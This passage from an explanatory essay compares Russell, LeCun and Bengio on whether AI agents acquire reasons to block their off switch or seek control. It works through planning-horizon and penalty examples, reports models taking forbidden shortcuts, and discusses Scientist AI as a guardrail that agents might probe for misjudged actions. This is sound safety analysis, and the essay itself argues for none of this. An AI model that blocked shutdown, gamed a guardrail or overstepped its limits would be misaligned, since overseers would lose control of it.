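LeCun also claimed that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. He said that people created companies to make a profit, and that fossil-fuel companies anticipated global warming five decades ago and planned a campaign that outwitted everyone else. LeCun had already conceded that laws sometimes fail to restrain companies and governments, which he considered a more immediate threat than AI. Russell's example shows that a powerful organisation can keep pursuing a harmful objective long after the harm is known, even though its staff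 presumably have ordinary social drives. It doesn't show that a machine would behave like an oil company.

By the end, the two agreed on more than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. He thought they still disagreed about how likely someone was to accidentally build a system with a bad, unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since systems learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. That was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but not of agents that look for another way to do a task when the first is blocked.

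Russell's evidence counts against LeCun's assumption that competent engineers will get safeguards right in advance. It doesn't prove that safeguards will fail, because it mostly concerns mistakes that people noticed and could correct.

### Changing the goal, the horizon or the resources

Some other design options address instrumental reasons more directly than removing social drives does, such as giving agents goals that end. How well this works depends on how engineers add up the rewards. If the coffee robot gets a separate reward for each errand and nothing it does now affects later ones, a penalty just over 0.01 is enough. If its objective is the total over a thousand errands, it still has a reason to keep running after delivering one cup, and the penalty has to exceed 10.

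In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could limit how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each hour it works, and each hour there is a 1 percent chance that somebody switches it off for good. Blocking the switch would take the first two hours, and the robot would earn nothing in that time, so a robot that planned only two hours ahead would have no reason to block it.

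| Hours the robot plans ahead | Expected reward if it leaves the switch alone | Expected reward if it blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 96.0 |

Blocking the switch becomes the better plan when the horizon reaches 23 hours, so a shorter horizon can remove the reason to seek control without any penalty. But this protects only against control that benefits the agent after a while. A robot that could block the switch in a second would need a far shorter horizon. A short horizon also makes the agent worse at long projects, which are much of what companies want agents for.

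Bengio and colleagues also suggest limiting what an agent knows and can do. A system that knows only about driving, and can only steer and brake, has few ways to take over anything else. They think such narrow agents might be safe enough to use, though several could still collude. Limits on money or computing power work similarly, but a limit too tight for the task can backfire. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took forbidden shortcuts much more often when the official route was blocked. So an agent with a small budget needs an acceptable way to report that the budget isn't enough.

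Designers could also make resources not worth guarding, since animals tend not to guard food that is plentiful or hard to defend. They could give each agent its own supply of computing power, so that it gains nothing by shutting others out. Or they could make every permission expire after an hour and not let agents renew their own, so that no agent could keep others out for long. A plentiful supply won't satisfy an agent that can always use more, but expiring permissions could still restrain it.

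The same idea applies to the off switch. Suppose a second robot has a 95 percent chance of finishing the errand if somebody switches the coffee robot off. The first robot's expected value is then 0.9995 if it leaves the switch alone, so a penalty of just over 0.0005 is enough to stop it from blocking the switch. Without a second robot, the penalty would have to be twenty times as large. The second robot reduces the incentive to block the switch only if the first robot's goal is for the coffee to arrive, rather than to deliver the coffee itself.

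### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that, to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. They propose building a system called Scientist AI instead, which is intelligent but has almost no ways to act and no goals of its own. It answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is.

A goal here means a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs by estimating probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if engineers artificially gave cats twice as much weight.

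A world model in the Scientist AI proposes theories to explain its data, and a second component uses those theories to answer questions. Ideally, the answer to a question about y in context x is the probability:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ contains the system's assumptions before it sees any data, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n data points. Each question has only one correct answer, so the system can't choose between answers based on their effects.

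The system learns from human text but is not supposed to imitate it. When it reads a claim, it treats as fact only that somebody made the claim, then estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a company writes that its robot never blocks the off switch, and the system initially gives this a 50 percent chance of being true. It estimates a 100 percent chance that the company would write this if it were true and an 80 percent chance if it were false. The probability that the claim is true then rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 percent. Similarly, the system could read a thousand stories about machines that fear death and learn what people write about machines, without starting to act like those machines. If this works, it would avoid the main drawback of training without human text.

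Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal argument for why such a system shouldn't develop goals by accident. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. A system that made the world easier to predict would gain nothing, because its score depends only on data it already has. Their main result is an upper bound:

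chance that training produces a dangerous system ≤ C × R

They group possible systems by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training favours some systems over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a harmful plan to be safe.

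This is a counting argument, like the theorems that most goals favour staying on, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Thorstad's objection to those theorems is that counting possibilities is weak evidence of what training will produce, and it applies here too. Bengio and colleagues do better in one respect, since C explicitly represents the effect of training. However, they argue that C is small without measuring it. They also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but give no finished method for it.

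A user could also reintroduce goals by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and having another program carry out the answers. The 2026 argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the system, misuse, or interactions between several such systems.

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if the probability is too high. Unlike LeCun's penalty, which a valuable enough task could outweigh, the guardrail would block the coffee robot's harmful actions however valuable its task was. The robot would still have a reason to look for harmful actions that the guardrail misjudges as safe.

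Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the research has made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model into the first guardrail, and to train a system from scratch only later. Early versions may therefore inherit some of the human habits that the full design is meant to avoid.

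Scientist AI would still be social in some senses, since it would learn largely from what people write and be used to answer their questions. If it didn't seek control, that would be because it had no goal that control would help it achieve.

### Should AI have goals at all?

Bengio wants the most capable AI systems to predict without pursuing any goals. LeCun argued against this position in a February 2026 post, which the personal blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He defends what he calls objective-driven AI, in which a machine has explicit goals and engineers restrain it with guardrails.

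LeCun's and Bengio's designs both include a model of the world that predicts the results of actions, and neither man wants to rely on imitating human text. LeCun's machine also has a task, and it searches for the actions that best complete it. Without the task and the search, it would be fairly close to Bengio's predictor.

The blog's own commentary criticizes both positions. It argues that any objective will be incomplete, so LeCun's machines would need very robust constraints, verified containment and limits on how far they can modify themselves. It also warns that Bengio's system might only be able to give advice, or might acquire a goal if training rewards accuracy. Bengio and colleagues addressed the worry about an acquired goal in July 2026. They agree that a system that cared about its future accuracy could have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, so they want to keep everything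 that happens after a prediction out of their system's training.

The worry about advice is harder to answer, because many people want machines that do things. Somebody who connects a predictor to a program that acts on its answers has built an agent with a goal, and then has to restrain it, which is the problem LeCun is working on. They would at least have a predictor to check the agent's plans. LeCun's machine would make and check its plans with the same model of the world, so a mistake in that model could affect both the plan and the check. A separate predictor might avoid that mistake, unless it had learned the same one from the same data.
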